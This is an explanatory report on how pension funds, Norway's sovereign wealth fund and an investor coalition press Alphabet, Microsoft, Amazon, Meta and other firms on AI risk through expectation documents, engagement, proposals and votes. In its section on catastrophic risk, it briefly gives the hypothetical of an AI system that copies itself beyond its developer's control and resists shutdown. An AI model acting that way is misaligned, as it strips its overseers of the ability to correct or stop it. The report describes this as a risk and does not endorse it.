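# Asset-owner expectations and shareholder proposals on AI risk at technology companies

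## What asset owners can do about AI risk

Asset owners are institutions, such as pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, insurers, university endowments and foundations, that invest money for their own beneficiaries. Together they own part of nearly every large listed company, including the technology companies that build AI. Since 2023, some of them have pressed Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, as shareholders, on the risks of AI. They publish what they expect of companies, talk to boards in private (often together with other investors), and file or vote on shareholder proposals, which are requests that a shareholder writes and all shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. The harms they raise range from biased hiring software to lost jobs. Some AI researchers also warn of catastrophe, but it is much less clear that investors' documents cover that risk.

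### Owners and managers

An investor counts as an asset owner if it sits at the top of the investment chain and answers directly to beneficiaries or to a government, according to *Become an asset owner signatory*, the membership page of the UN-supported Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). An asset manager, such as BlackRock or Vanguard, invests other people's money for a fee.

Wells, Wagstaff and Attwooll analysed the reports that 380 asset owners, with $15.6 trillion between them, filed with the network in 2025. About 90% of these owners give at least some of their assets to outside managers, who often vote the shares too. A manager may therefore vote against an owner's view on AI, as has happened on climate. According to Net Zero Investor's *Empowering managers on climate*, British asset owners lost votes at oil and gas companies to a majority that included managers they had hired.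 Owners can use hiring and sanctions to influence managers. Wells and colleagues found that 79% look at a manager's general voting policy when choosing one, and that 49% list ending the contract as a possible sanction. Fewer check how the manager voted on particular proposals, which would show whether they disagreed over AI.

*AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from the US shareholder advocacy group Majority Action, rates American public pension funds as more active on AI than American asset managers. The gap is smaller than this rating suggests, because none of the 25 largest institutions in either group mentions AI in its voting policy, and the two public funds that do mention it, in San Francisco and Vermont, are comparatively small.

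### Why one company matters to a fund that owns thousands

Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds shares in 7,201 companies, according to *Long-term value*, a publication by the fund's operator, Norges Bank Investment Management. There are two replies to the argument that misconduct at one company should hardly affect a fund this diversified.

Asset owners' portfolios are less diversified than the number of companies in them suggests. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* (2026) puts the ten largest US companies at about 25% of the MSCI All Country World Index, a benchmark for shares worldwide. Randazzo's *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions* describes how staff at a $94 billion pension fund in Los Angeles County discovered that it had unintentionally become concentrated in AI-related investments. For a fund in that position, bad management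 at a few technology companies is a large financial risk.

The other reply is the "universal owner" argument, which PRI was already making about pollution in 2010. An investor who owns a slice of the whole economy pays for the damage one company does, because its other holdings face higher taxes, insurance premiums and input prices. The legal scholar Madison Condon illustrated the argument with a calculation, which *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (Kahan and Rock, 2023) describes and then criticises. If BlackRock forced ExxonMobil and Chevron to cut emissions by 40%, and both share prices fell by 20% as a result, it would lose $6.3 billion on the two stakes but avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage to its portfolio, a net gain of $3.4 billion.

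This reasoning about emissions also applies to the damage an AI system does outside the company that built it. In principle it is strongest for a catastrophe, because a fund cannot diversify away from the collapse of the economy it invests in. But a catastrophe is also the hardest case to quantify, because experts disagree enormously about its probability, whereas Condon could start from published emissions figures.

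Kahan and Rock doubt that universal owners will act this way even on climate, for three reasons. Competitors may take the business that a restrained company gives up, leaving the owner with a loss and no gain. Corporate law treats each firm separately, so pushing a company to put its shareholders' other investments ahead of its own interests creates legal risk. And a manager with many clients owes a duty to each, so it can't hurt one client's portfolio to help another's.

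The competition objection seems to be the one that applies most strongly to AI. If Alphabet held back a dangerous model, a developer outside the fund's portfolio could train a similar one. The objection about clients applies most strongly to asset managers, though Kahan and Rock note that pension funds also keep separate pools of money for different groups of beneficiaries. They expect any investor who does act for the whole portfolio to do so "under the cloak of promoting single firm value". An investor who mentions only lawsuits and reputation when writing about AI may therefore have a wider motive, but readers can't tell that from the text.

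### Why the usual targets are Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Asset owners need shares in a company to put shareholder pressure on it. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), were private, so an ordinary pension fund had no vote in either. Alphabet and Meta, which also trained frontier models, were listed. So were Microsoft and Amazon, which developed their own models, had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, and sold access to those developers' models through their cloud services. Any fund that tracks a broad index of American or world shares owns all four listed companies.

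Not every investor agrees that these are the best targets for engagement. Majority Action reports that the asset manager Federated Hermes concentrates on smaller companies that build AI into business software, because it gets better access to their management and thinks they decide how most people will encounter AI. This strategy is reasonable for harms that depend on how customers use a model, but it does much less about dangers that arise while a frontier developer is training one.

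### The instruments, from mildest to harshest

A fund with one or two per cent of a company cannot give it orders, but it can make it uncomfortable for the company to refuse its requests. Norges Bank Investment Management says of its own role that "we cannot direct companies to take action". The methods available to investors differ a good deal in how much pressure they apply, and investors do not always use them in sequence.

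The mildest step an asset owner can take is to publish an expectation document, which states how it wants companies to handle an issue. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has issued these since 2008, on subjects from tax to children's rights (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Expectation documents*). A company can ignore such a document without immediate consequences, but the investor can later use it to judge the company in meetings and when deciding how to vote.

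Engagement, which comes next, is private dialogue in which the investor asks a company to change its conduct or disclosure. It may begin with a meeting and move on to a formal letter to the board. Norges Bank Investment Management held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies in 2025 and discussed governance or sustainability at 1,498 of those meetings. Its breakdown by topic lists 422 meetings on climate change and 16 on data privacy. It has no separate line for AI, although AI may well have come up under other headings. Because these talks are private, outsiders can rarely tell what the investor asked for or whether the request had any effect.

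The Norwegian fund tried to measure the effect of its engagement on companies' climate targets. It compared 59 companies it had asked to adopt net-zero emissions targets with two groups of similar companies it had not approached. Of the 59, 17% set science-based targets, a higher rate than in either comparison group. This is mildly encouraging, but 17% is about ten companies, and some of the difference may come from how the fund chose which companies to approach.

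Asset owners can raise AI risk publicly by filing a shareholder proposal. In the United States, Rule 14a-8 requires a company to print qualifying proposals in its proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, may abolish the rule. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) sets out a plan to do so.

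Nearly all proposals under the rule are "precatory", meaning that they are requests rather than commands (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Atkins on Challenges to Non-Binding Shareholder Proposals & DE/TX Law*, 2025). The lawyer Salvatore Saltarelli writes on Oxford Law Blogs that they leave the board's discretion "entirely intact". If 60% of the votes at a company favour a report on AI safety, the company must disclose the count, but the board may still decline to write the report. The vote by itself gives no shareholder a right to one.

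Companies can feel pressure to take shareholder proposals seriously even though they are non-binding, Attanayake (2026) reports in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*. Norges Bank Investment Management has found that support for a proposal "can prompt boards to act", especially when that support is large. A board that ignores a large vote also faces the same shareholders at the next director election.

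Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting* (2025) explains that shareholder proposals in Japan and Australia have to be binding, usually as amendments to the company's constitution. This can work against the filer, because the fund may agree with a request but still think it too prescriptive for a company's bylaws.

Voting against directors is a harsher step because it targets individuals. The Norwegian fund treats it as "a point of escalation" for when talks have failed or something specific has gone badly wrong. The fund rarely takes this step. In 2025 it backed 94% of the directors it voted on, and it opposed directors over environmental or social risk at only 35 companies. The law firm Cooley's *Will Lack of Shareholder Proposals Mean More ‘Vote No’ Campaigns?* raises the possibility that investors will vote against directors more often if companies can keep proposals off the ballot.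 Such votes have limited power at Alphabet and Meta, where dual-class shares give the founders enough votes to outvote everyone else.

A few pension funds have said when they would vote against a director over AI. San Francisco's policy, which Majority Action reprints, is to consider doing so where poor oversight of AI "has resulted in material harm to shareholders". Vermont's is similar. The British railway pension fund Railpen looks for evidence of "egregious social impact" together with inadequate governance. Its test therefore covers harm to people who own no shares. All three policies apply only after harm has occurred. That can work for a discriminatory product, which a company can withdraw and apologise for, but a vote after a catastrophe would come too late to help prevent it.

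As a last resort, asset owners can sell their shares. Norges Bank Investment Management divested from 58 companies in 2025 on grounds of risk, and has made 633 such decisions since 2012. Selling protects the fund from trouble at that company, but it also ends the fund's vote and passes the shares to someone who may care less. If the company goes on to damage the wider economy, the fund's remaining holdings still suffer. Selling the biggest technology companies is especially difficult because they make up so much of the market that a fund without them would drift far from the benchmark its overseers use to judge it.

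A fund can have all these tools and make little use of them. Reuters reported in May 2026 that a Norwegian environmental group had examined the fund's climate votes and concluded that the fund was falling short of its own ambitions.

### Present-day harm and catastrophic risk

Present-day harm is harm that AI products already cause. Examples include a recruitment tool that marks down women's applications and a fake video of a candidate, made with an image generator, that spreads on a social network in the week of an election. Railpen's voting policy has a typical investor's list: discrimination, misinformation, breaches of privacy, emissions from power use and job losses.

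Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, societal collapse or permanent loss of human control over AI. One example is a model that helps a small group make and release a virus that kills millions. Another is an AI system that pursues its own aims, copies itself to computers its developer can't control and resists attempts to shut it down.

Catastrophic harm differs from other harm in its scale and in whether anyone could repair it afterwards. Investors' vocabulary can blur this distinction. They often use "systemic" or "system-level" risk to mean risk that runs through the whole portfolio, and much of what they include is far from catastrophic. For instance, Pension Policy International's *US. State And Local Pensions Must Confront AI’s Systemic Risks* is about data centres' electricity use and the resulting emissions.

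Many investor documents are based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states must protect human rights, companies must respect them, and people whose rights a company has harmed must be able to get a remedy. The main task for a company is human-rights due diligence, a process for finding, preventing and accounting for its harm to people's rights. This covers both actual and potential harm, so it could include catastrophic risk, though the Principles do not mention it.

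### Four levels of coverage

Documents vary in how fully they address catastrophic risk, and four levels are enough to grade most of them. The sentences in the table are invented.

| Level | Test | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The text deals only with other harms | "The company should test its recruitment software for bias every year and publish the results." |
| Broad enough to include it | The wording would cover a catastrophe, but the text never mentions one | "The board should identify and reduce severe risks that the company's AI poses to society." |
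| Named in the argument | The text gives catastrophe as a reason, but asks for something more general | "Since experts warn that AI could cause mass deaths, the company should report on how its board oversees AI." |
| Action requested | The request itself concerns catastrophic risk | "The company should state which test results would make it stop training a model that could help someone build a biological weapon." |

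An asset owner can grade a document by reading the request without its supporting argument, then asking whether the company could do everything requested and still do nothing about catastrophe. A company could satisfy the third sentence this way, with a report on board committees and director training, however alarming the preamble, but it could not satisfy the fourth. The second sentence depends on who reads it, because a company that takes severe risk to mean data breaches can comply in good faith and never consider anything worse.

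Single words are poor evidence because they can have different meanings. "Safety" in a proposal to Meta may mean the safety of children on Instagram. "Existential" sometimes describes a threat to the company's business. "Human oversight" usually means that a person reviews a decision about a loan or a job, not that someone can shut down a system that resists. If a phrase could have either meaning and the surrounding text doesn't make clear which, it can support a grade no higher than the second level.

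## What Norway's fund and other asset owners expect of companies

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its position on responsible AI, which it calls a "view", in August 2023. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, and its chief governance and compliance officer, Carine Smith Ihenacho, wrote the document with their corporate governance team. They addressed it to every company in the portfolio, including supermarket chains that have bought a chatbot and developers of frontier models.

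Tangen and Smith Ihenacho expect AI to bring "great opportunities but also severe and uncharted risks". The company itself could face regulation, failed operations or a damaged reputation. People outside it could lose privacy, security or personal freedom or face discrimination, and societies could be exposed to large-scale misinformation and manipulation. As a baseline, NBIM wants companies to build on the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are recommendations from governments.

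NBIM expects companies to do more if they could cause more harm. It places "a particular responsibility" on companies that develop or own AI systems, so it expects more of Alphabet than of a supermarket. But it gives developers no separate list, so they have to infer most of the extra duties from general wording.

### Board accountability

NBIM holds the board of directors accountable for how a company develops and uses AI. It expects directors to ensure the company's strategy balances the competitive value of new technology against its risks, including those to people outside the company. Directors need expertise and resources in proportion to the company's exposure to do this.

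The company should also adopt written AI policies, and its board should oversee them. NBIM suggests aligning the policies with human-rights standards, the OECD AI Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The last two are intergovernmental texts that don't legally bind companies. The company should tailor the policies to its own uses of AI and update them regularly. The board should also oversee the company's culture so that staff follow the policies.

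This is probably the easiest part of the view to satisfy on paper. A developer could adopt a policy that cites the OECD principles, assign it to a board committee and arrange training for directors. NBIM does not say when a board should delay or cancel a product, and the word "balance" leaves that decision to the directors. This is consistent with how the fund treats companies generally. In NBIM's *Responsible investment 2025*, Smith Ihenacho writes that the fund does not "dictate operational decisions".

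### Transparency and explainability

NBIM wants companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested the AI systems they develop or use, and how those systems "align with human values and intent". The people a system affects should be able to judge its accuracy and reliability. Auditors, regulators and other trusted third parties should get enough information to verify the system and assess its risks for themselves.

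The remaining demands are that a company make clear when someone is dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic content, tell people how AI contributed to a decision about them, and give them access to a remedy if it harmed them. In Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms*, Smith Ihenacho gave the example of a customer asking the company, "Why did I not get the loan?"

A bank that uses a simple scoring formula can answer that question, but one that uses a large language model may struggle, because even the model's developer usually can't trace why it produced a particular answer. NBIM concedes that explanation gets harder as models grow more complex, but it does not say whether a company should keep using a system it cannot explain. This matters a great deal to frontier developers. They can describe how they trained a model and publish its test results, but it is unclear whether NBIM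 would accept that as an explanation.

### Risk management

NBIM expects companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to their business, to people and to society. This includes evaluating each system's limits and what could happen if it fails. NBIM also asks for safeguards on privacy, security and non-discrimination, for "effective human oversight and control", and for particular care where AI affects children or other vulnerable people. It recommends using diverse teams and datasets, and consulting the people affected, to catch harmful bias.

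NBIM wants additional controls for systems that can pose "particularly severe risks to people, society or business outcomes". It does not define "particularly severe", and how far the phrase extends to catastrophic risks is discussed in the later comparison of documents.

NBIM's most demanding request is that independent parties verify and regularly audit AI systems, guidelines and risk management processes. A developer that relied entirely on its own staff to test its models would fall short. But NBIM does not specify who counts as independent, what an auditor should test, or whether the company should publish the results, so a narrow audit of data protection might satisfy the request.

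It is also somewhat unclear what developers are responsible for when a customer causes harm. Under the view, companies should prevent and reduce harm across the AI value chain where they "cause or contribute to" it. Suppose a criminal rents a model through Microsoft's cloud service and uses it for fraud. Microsoft did not cause the fraud, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it contributed. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Consumer interests*, a formal expectation document, is clearer because it asks companies to reduce the harm from foreseeable misuse of their products, "including by third parties".

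### Regulation and an international oversight body

The view also supports regulation, which is unusual for an investor's statement to companies. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho argue that a long-term, diversified investor gains from "comprehensive and cohesive regulation of AI" because it makes innovation safer and markets more predictable. They favour global accountability mechanisms, clear safety standards and certainty about who is liable when AI causes harm.

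This partly answers Kahan and Rock's objection that rivals will take the business a restrained company gives up. A rule that binds all developers removes that problem, and a fund that owns most of the listed ones loses little if they all slow down together. NBIM does not make this argument explicitly, but its appeal to its position as a diversified investor suggests a similar one.

NBIM is more cautious about an international oversight body. The view notes that "many experts and companies" have pointed to such a body as a suitable solution, but it does not endorse the idea, describe the powers the body would have or ask companies to support it. It asks companies that own or develop AI systems to "engage constructively and transparently" with regulators and standard setters. A company could oppose a particular AI bill and still meet that request, provided it did so openly.

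Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) tightened this a little in 2024, when it published a separate view on corporate lobbying. *Responsible investment 2024* says companies should align their lobbying with their public statements, especially on material issues, and gives climate change as the example. The same principle would apply to a developer that called for AI regulation in public while its trade association worked against it.

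Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) promotes regulation by responding to consultations and meeting regulators. It does not engage with members of parliament or foreign governments, employ lobbyists or join coalitions aimed mainly at policymakers. It joined an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability and a World Economic Forum project on how investors should handle AI, according to its *Responsible investment 2023*.

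### How a view differs from an expectation document

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) describes its views as "point-in-time opinions on topical issues". Its expectation documents have a higher status, and NBIM says that they "form the basis of our dialogue with companies". They cover ten subjects, including climate change, human rights and tax, but not AI.

The fund organises much of its follow-up around those subjects. In 2024 NBIM wrote to 107 companies whose reporting fell short on one or more of nine topics, none of which was AI. It also gives companies "expectation scores" for their disclosures and uses the scores to decide which companies to engage with and how to vote. The results it published for 2025 cover nature, human rights, climate and corruption. A company that publishes nothing about its AI systems might therefore attract less systematic attention than one that publishes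 nothing about its emissions.

AI does have a place in the formal system, however, through the document on consumer interests. NBIM released it in the same month as the view, and it has a section on data governance, privacy and responsible AI that refers readers to the view for more. Several of the view's demands reappear there as formal expectations:

- policies for data and AI that follow international guidelines
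- risk management that protects privacy, security, non-discrimination and human oversight
- additional controls for AI that could pose particularly severe risks to people or society
- information about how the company designed, trained and tested its systems

The consumer document leaves out some of the strongest material. It does not ask for independent verification or regular audits of AI systems, or mention alignment with human values. Its suggestions for what companies might report on data, privacy and AI include data breaches, content removal requests and the number of verified human users, none of which measures how safe a model is. The document also frames AI as a consumer issue, which fits a chatbot or a lending tool well enough, but less well where the people harmed have never bought anything from the company.

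NBIM can drop a dated opinion more easily than a standing expectation, and its actions in the following years give some reason to think it did. The difference in status is easy to exaggerate, though, because neither document binds a company and NBIM has raised the view directly with boards.

### What NBIM did with its view

In 2023 NBIM shared its view on AI with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings. It discussed AI at 631 company meetings that year, about a fifth of the total and up from 177 the year before. The figure includes any meeting where AI came up. Many of those conversations were probably about how the company would make money from AI, since portfolio managers, who choose investments, attend most of the fund's company meetings.

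The number of companies in "thematic dialogues" is more informative. In these, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) discusses one subject with a selected group of companies over a period. It started one on responsible AI in 2023 with five technology companies that "play a key role" in developing AI. By the end of 2024 it had grown to 15 companies, including consumer businesses that use AI. NBIM's *Thematic dialogues in 2024* also lists a separate dialogue with 11 health-care companies. Neither list names the companies.

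The fund's lists for 2023 and 2024 include no AI dialogue with the financial sector, although NBIM told Reuters in August 2023 that it would concentrate on health care, finance and large technology companies. Smith Ihenacho's example of a harmed customer was also someone refused a loan.

NBIM's stated aims were the same for the technology and health-care groups: to convey its view, understand each company's governance and risk management, and encourage due diligence "as appropriate". In its general method, NBIM distinguishes objectives to convey or understand something from "impact" objectives, which require the company to do something specific, such as carry out a human rights impact assessment. NBIM could achieve the first two aims in a couple of meetings without the company changing anything. Only the third aim concerns the company's conduct, and NBIM has published no deadline or test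 for it.

In August 2024, a year after the view appeared, Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that boards still had "a lot of competence building" to do, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). She wanted directors as a group, rather than one AI expert recruited to each board, to know the company's AI policy, whether its uses of AI were high or low risk, where customers encountered AI and whether the company was open about it.

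With technology companies, she said, the fund spent more time on governance structure: "Is the board involved? Do you have a proper policy on AI?" These are reasonable opening questions for a company that has just started to use AI, but they seem undemanding for the large developers, which could answer yes to both and still release a model their own engineers thought unsafe. The view would support harder questions, such as who outside the company had tested its latest model. NBIM may have asked them in private, but there is no evidence of this in the interview.

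By 2025 AI had almost disappeared from Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM's) public account of its work with companies. NBIM reports no AI dialogue for that year and no count of meetings about AI. This may be partly because its report replaces thematic dialogues with a broader category, "risk-based dialogues". There were 66 of these, and some could have concerned AI. NBIM did follow up on one of its 2023 priorities within responsible AI, children's experience of digital environments. In 2025 it and UNICEF launched guidance on how companies should report on this. UNICEF's review of 195 corporate reports had found meaningful disclosure at only 27% of companies.

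Otherwise, the 2025 report mostly covers the fund's own use of AI. NBIM uses language models to screen each company for links to forced labour, corruption or fraud on the day it enters the equity portfolio. It also used AI to examine the notes of 32,000 company meetings to see how often climate change had come up. It published no equivalent analysis of how its conversations about AI had gone.

As of July 2026, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) had not revised the view, and its website still carried the 2023 text. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho had expected their approach to "evolve over time". *Strategy 28*, NBIM's plan for 2026 to 2028, says the fund will "develop and sharpen" its expectation documents, which could lead to a separate document on AI. But the plan's chapter on responsible investment mentions AI only as a tool the fund will use in its analysis.

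In November 2025 Norway's finance ministry introduced temporary ethical guidelines that stop Norges Bank from excluding more companies on ethical grounds. A government committee had until 15 October 2026 to report on a permanent framework. NBIM can still sell shares in a company whose conduct it considers a financial risk.

### How other pension funds approach AI

Majority Action's brief describes the voting policies of Railpen, San Francisco and Vermont, which specify the failures that could lead these owners to vote against a director. NBIM sets out good practice at some length, but neither its view nor its consumer document states what failure would lead it to do so.

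| Investor | Main text on AI | What it wants or watches for | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBIM (Norway) | A view, and part of an expectation document | Board oversight, explainable systems, risk management; independent audits in the view only | Dialogue with the company |
| Railpen (UK) | Voting policy | Discrimination, misinformation, breaches of privacy, emissions, job losses | Possible vote against directors after "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance |
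| San Francisco and Vermont (US) | Voting policies | Poor board oversight of AI | Possible vote against directors after material harm to shareholders |

NBIM does sometimes vote against directors over harm to society, although the table may suggest otherwise. In 2025 it opposed directors at seven companies over social risks, under a general policy on boards that fail to oversee such risks. But a Meta director who read only NBIM's two AI texts would learn what NBIM wants and nothing about the consequences of refusing. From Railpen's policy, the same director would learn that serious social harm could lead to votes against directors, but would get less guidance on how to prevent that harm. Combining the two approaches would put more pressure on a company than either does alone. For example, an investor could request independent audits, as NBIM does, and vote against the responsible directors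 if no audit takes place.

### Urging companies to adopt AI

NBIM also wants companies to use AI, and has been blunter about this than about risk. Tangen told Reuters in 2023 that companies that did not engage with AI "would disqualify themselves as being complete morons". He expected companies to use it "for the best possible benefit of the business", as long as they did so "in the right way". A year later Smith Ihenacho said the fund did not "want to discourage the use of AI".

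The fund applies the same advice to itself. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, Tangen (2026) told a Norwegian parliamentary committee that all 680 employees use AI daily and that staff surveys show a productivity gain of more than 20%. Between 2023 and 2025 the fund cut its trading costs by 30%, or 4.8 billion kroner, partly through AI. In its new strategy, the fund says it is "all-in on AI" and aims to halve manual processes, according to European Pensions' *NBIM ‘all-in on AI’ as it publishes updated strategy*. It also promises to be at the forefront of "responsible AI" in asset management.

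Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) bases its support for both AI adoption and responsible use on its mandate to earn the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk. On this reasoning, adopting AI raises returns and using it responsibly protects them. NBIM writes that responsible AI matters for "well-functioning markets and legitimate products and services" and could affect the fund's returns over time. The supermarket and the bank should therefore both adopt AI and check it for bias, because a discriminatory system loses customers and attracts fines.

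This works well where irresponsible conduct eventually hurts the company, but less well where the company keeps the profit while other people bear the harm, or where being first to market is worth more than being careful. In those cases, a board that follows NBIM's advice has to trade one goal against the other, and the view contains no rule for doing so. The closest NBIM comes to an answer is regulation, which companies do not control.

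The fund's finances add to this tension. Tangen told the committee that it had earned 1,614 billion kroner in five years from the seven largest US technology companies, equal to nearly 8% of its value at the end of 2025. At that date its ten largest holdings, seven of them US technology companies, made up 21.3% of its equity portfolio, a concentration he called unlike anything in the fund's history. An investor in this position has equally strong reasons to want those companies well governed and to dislike anything that slows their growth. In the speech Tangen discussed AI as a tool, a source of profit, a security threat and a cause of concentration in the portfolio, but he did not mention what the fund asks of the companies that build AI.

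## Investor coalitions and their toolkits

Norway's fund is large enough to get meetings with most boards by itself. Smaller investors, such as church endowments and mid-sized asset managers, often aren't, so they form coalitions in which a few members approach each company and share what they learn with the rest. *A human-centred architecture for AI* (2024), by the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand, adds that the issues are so broad and the technology companies so large that one investor has little chance of making an impact alone.

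One of these groups, the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, has published enough about its work for outsiders to check some of its claims. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), an Amsterdam non-profit that rates companies on their contribution to the UN's development goals, launched it in September 2022 with 32 investors and 12 civil-society groups. By November 2025 it had 64 investors, with $11.3 trillion under management, and 14 civil-society groups.

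The $11.3 trillion figure covers everything the members manage, not only their shares in technology companies. Most of it is clients' money, because the four lead investors (Fidelity International, Boston Common, Candriam and Amundi) and most other members are asset managers. The asset owners include the Church Commissioners for England, who run the Church of England's endowment, and Nest, a British workplace pension scheme. Norway's fund, BlackRock and Vanguard are not on the member list.

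### How an engagement runs

The coalition starts from WBA's Digital Inclusion Benchmark, which rates large technology companies on what they publish. Researchers send each company their draft findings, and the company can point them to public documents they missed. In 2021 the researchers found that only 20 of 150 companies had disclosed a commitment to ethical AI principles. The other 130 became the list of companies to write to.

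The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2022) then set out publicly what the investors wanted. It contained one specific request, that companies publicly commit to following a set of principles for developing and using AI ethically. A shared statement saves each investor from drafting its own request and shows a company how many investors want the same thing.

The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) wrote to the 130 companies in August 2022, and seven replied immediately, according to AIwire (2022). Investors then followed up with 44 of the companies that had no published principles. WBA's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) lists the four questions that guided these conversations: how the company defined AI in its business, how it built ethics into development, who was responsible for this, and whether it planned to publish principles.

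The person who answers investors usually works on the company's investor relations team. That team can bring in colleagues who work on human rights or product safety, or it can keep investors from reaching them.

Afterwards, investors send WBA an update, compare notes on quarterly calls and follow each company's progress on a shared platform, as PRI (2025) describes in a case study. WBA's published scores leave out what companies say in these private meetings, because they measure disclosure. In 2023 it tested a scale with a maximum of two points, made up of eight quarter-points. A company could earn half the total by having AI principles, clearly committing to them, writing its own rather than borrowing someone else's, and putting them in a separate document. The other four quarter-points were for:

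- respect for human rights in the principles
- a committee that oversees ethical AI
- an explanation of how the company applies the principles
- human-rights impact assessments of AI, which are studies of how a system could harm people's rights

Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft and Telefónica got full marks. A company could get half marks without changing a single product.

Each member of the coalition makes its own voting decisions, and WBA does not speak for any of them. A company that ignores the coalition's letter therefore risks displeasing 64 investors, though some may hold very small stakes in it.

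### From publishing principles to applying them

By September 2023, 28 companies had replied, and 11 had ignored the investors or declined to talk. Those that declined often argued that AI's risks were not material or did not apply to their business. Media and communications firms that build equipment for internet and television access were especially likely to argue this, although some advertised voice control and personalised recommendations on their websites. One cloud computing company told investors that it avoided "controversial" uses such as biometrics, while it was buying other companies and adding AI to its products.

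The coalition widened its requests in February 2024. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024) asks companies to disclose their principles, how they govern AI from development to use, how they apply the principles to particular products, and how they assess AI's impact, especially on human rights in high-risk uses. The reasons it gives include discrimination, invasion of privacy and "unsafe" outcomes.

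The new requests are harder to satisfy with a well-written web page. The request on impact assessment is probably the most demanding, because the company has to gather information it may not have and may not want to publish.

The coalition also took over Candriam's campaign on facial recognition, set up working groups for chipmakers, telecom operators and online platforms, and expanded its list of target companies from 44 to 81.

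### The 2025 progress report

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) counts 76 companies that investors had tried to reach since 2022, though its annex names 77. Of the 76, 52 (68%) replied, including some that only acknowledged a letter. The number that agreed to a video meeting, 31, is therefore a better measure of dialogue. According to PRI's case study, in the second phase alone 37 companies had replied to letters and 26 were in active dialogue by then.

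Companies' willingness to talk varied by industry. Investors got some engagement from 16 of 20 hardware companies, 15 of 20 telecom operators and 10 of 17 software companies, but from none of the three entertainment companies they approached (Netflix, Spotify and Rogers). The biggest companies were the hardest to reach. Companies that answered only WBA's researchers had, on average, twice the revenue of those that answered only investors, although a few very large companies account for most of that gap.

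In 2023 and 2024, the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) measured what the 200 companies in its benchmark disclose. It published a new assessment a month after the progress report. The table combines the 2023 figures with those from WBA's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024) and *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*.

| Companies, out of 200, that | September 2023 | September 2024 | January 2026 |
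|---|---|---|---|
| publish AI principles | 52 | 71 | 77 |
| include human rights in them | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| explain how they apply them | 8 | 29 | no matching figure |
| conduct human-rights impact assessments of AI | 6 | 16 | 0 (stricter test) |

The last row falls from 16 to zero because WBA's new criteria for 2026 required proof of comprehensive assessments. Companies that claimed to do such assessments rarely disclosed which AI functions they had covered, who might be affected or what they had found. The only assessment that came close to meeting the criteria was one Microsoft commissioned of technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

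WBA's account of the four companies in 2024 and 2025 is mostly discouraging:

| Company | Response to investors | Response to WBA's researchers | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Detailed dialogue | Yes | Gave investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| Alphabet | Cursory acknowledgement at most | Yes | WBA praises its published framework for assessing AI risk |
| Amazon | Cursory acknowledgement at most | Yes | WBA lists it among the giants with a poor record of engagement |
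| Meta | None | Yes | WBA lists it among the giants with a poor record of engagement |

A company can publish a good deal about AI risk and still ignore investors who ask about it, as Alphabet's row shows. By contrast, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, talked to investors but still had no public AI principles in January 2026.

WBA calls the silence of the largest companies "a major setback". It recommends that investors escalate by seeking formal dialogue with boards, naming companies that don't respond, and filing shareholder proposals where there is clear evidence of risk or harm. WBA has itself published a list of which companies replied. Publicity probably won't influence Meta much, because its founder controls the vote and the company didn't respond even when investors approached it privately.

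### Did the engagement cause companies to publish principles?

The World Benchmarking Alliance's (WBA) main evidence of the coalition's influence is a before-and-after comparison of the 100 companies in its first benchmark. Between 2020 and 2021, the number with published AI principles rose from 14 to 15. After the coalition formed in early 2022, the number roughly doubled in just over a year. WBA's *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour* describes this change as "coinciding" with the engagement. Some companies also told the coalition privately that investor pressure had prompted or sped up their decision. This is the best direct evidence of influence, but WBA doesn't name the companies, and they may have said this to shareholders out of politeness.

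The obvious alternative explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the coalition's public launch. WBA itself credits the release with starting a global AI race. The European Union was also negotiating its AI Act at the time. Technology companies would therefore have had good reasons to publish AI principles in 2023 even if no investor had contacted them.

WBA also claims that 19 of the 44 companies investors approached in the first phase published principles for the first time. This number seems too high. In 2023 WBA counted 14 new publishers among the companies it had assessed before, then added five that had just joined the benchmark to reach 19. But it dates the principles of four of those five (Capgemini, HPE, Juniper and NXP) to 2021, before the engagement began. Even 14 may be too many, because Cisco, Dell, Naspers, Xiaomi and Yandex, which WBA says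 adopted principles in 2022, are not on its 2025 list of companies that investors tried to engage. Some of them may have received only the letter from WBA.

A fairer test would compare companies that investors contacted with similar ones they left alone. WBA has not published such a comparison, but its data allow a crude one for 2025, when nine companies reported AI principles for the first time:

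| Group | Companies that first reported principles in 2025 |
|---|---|
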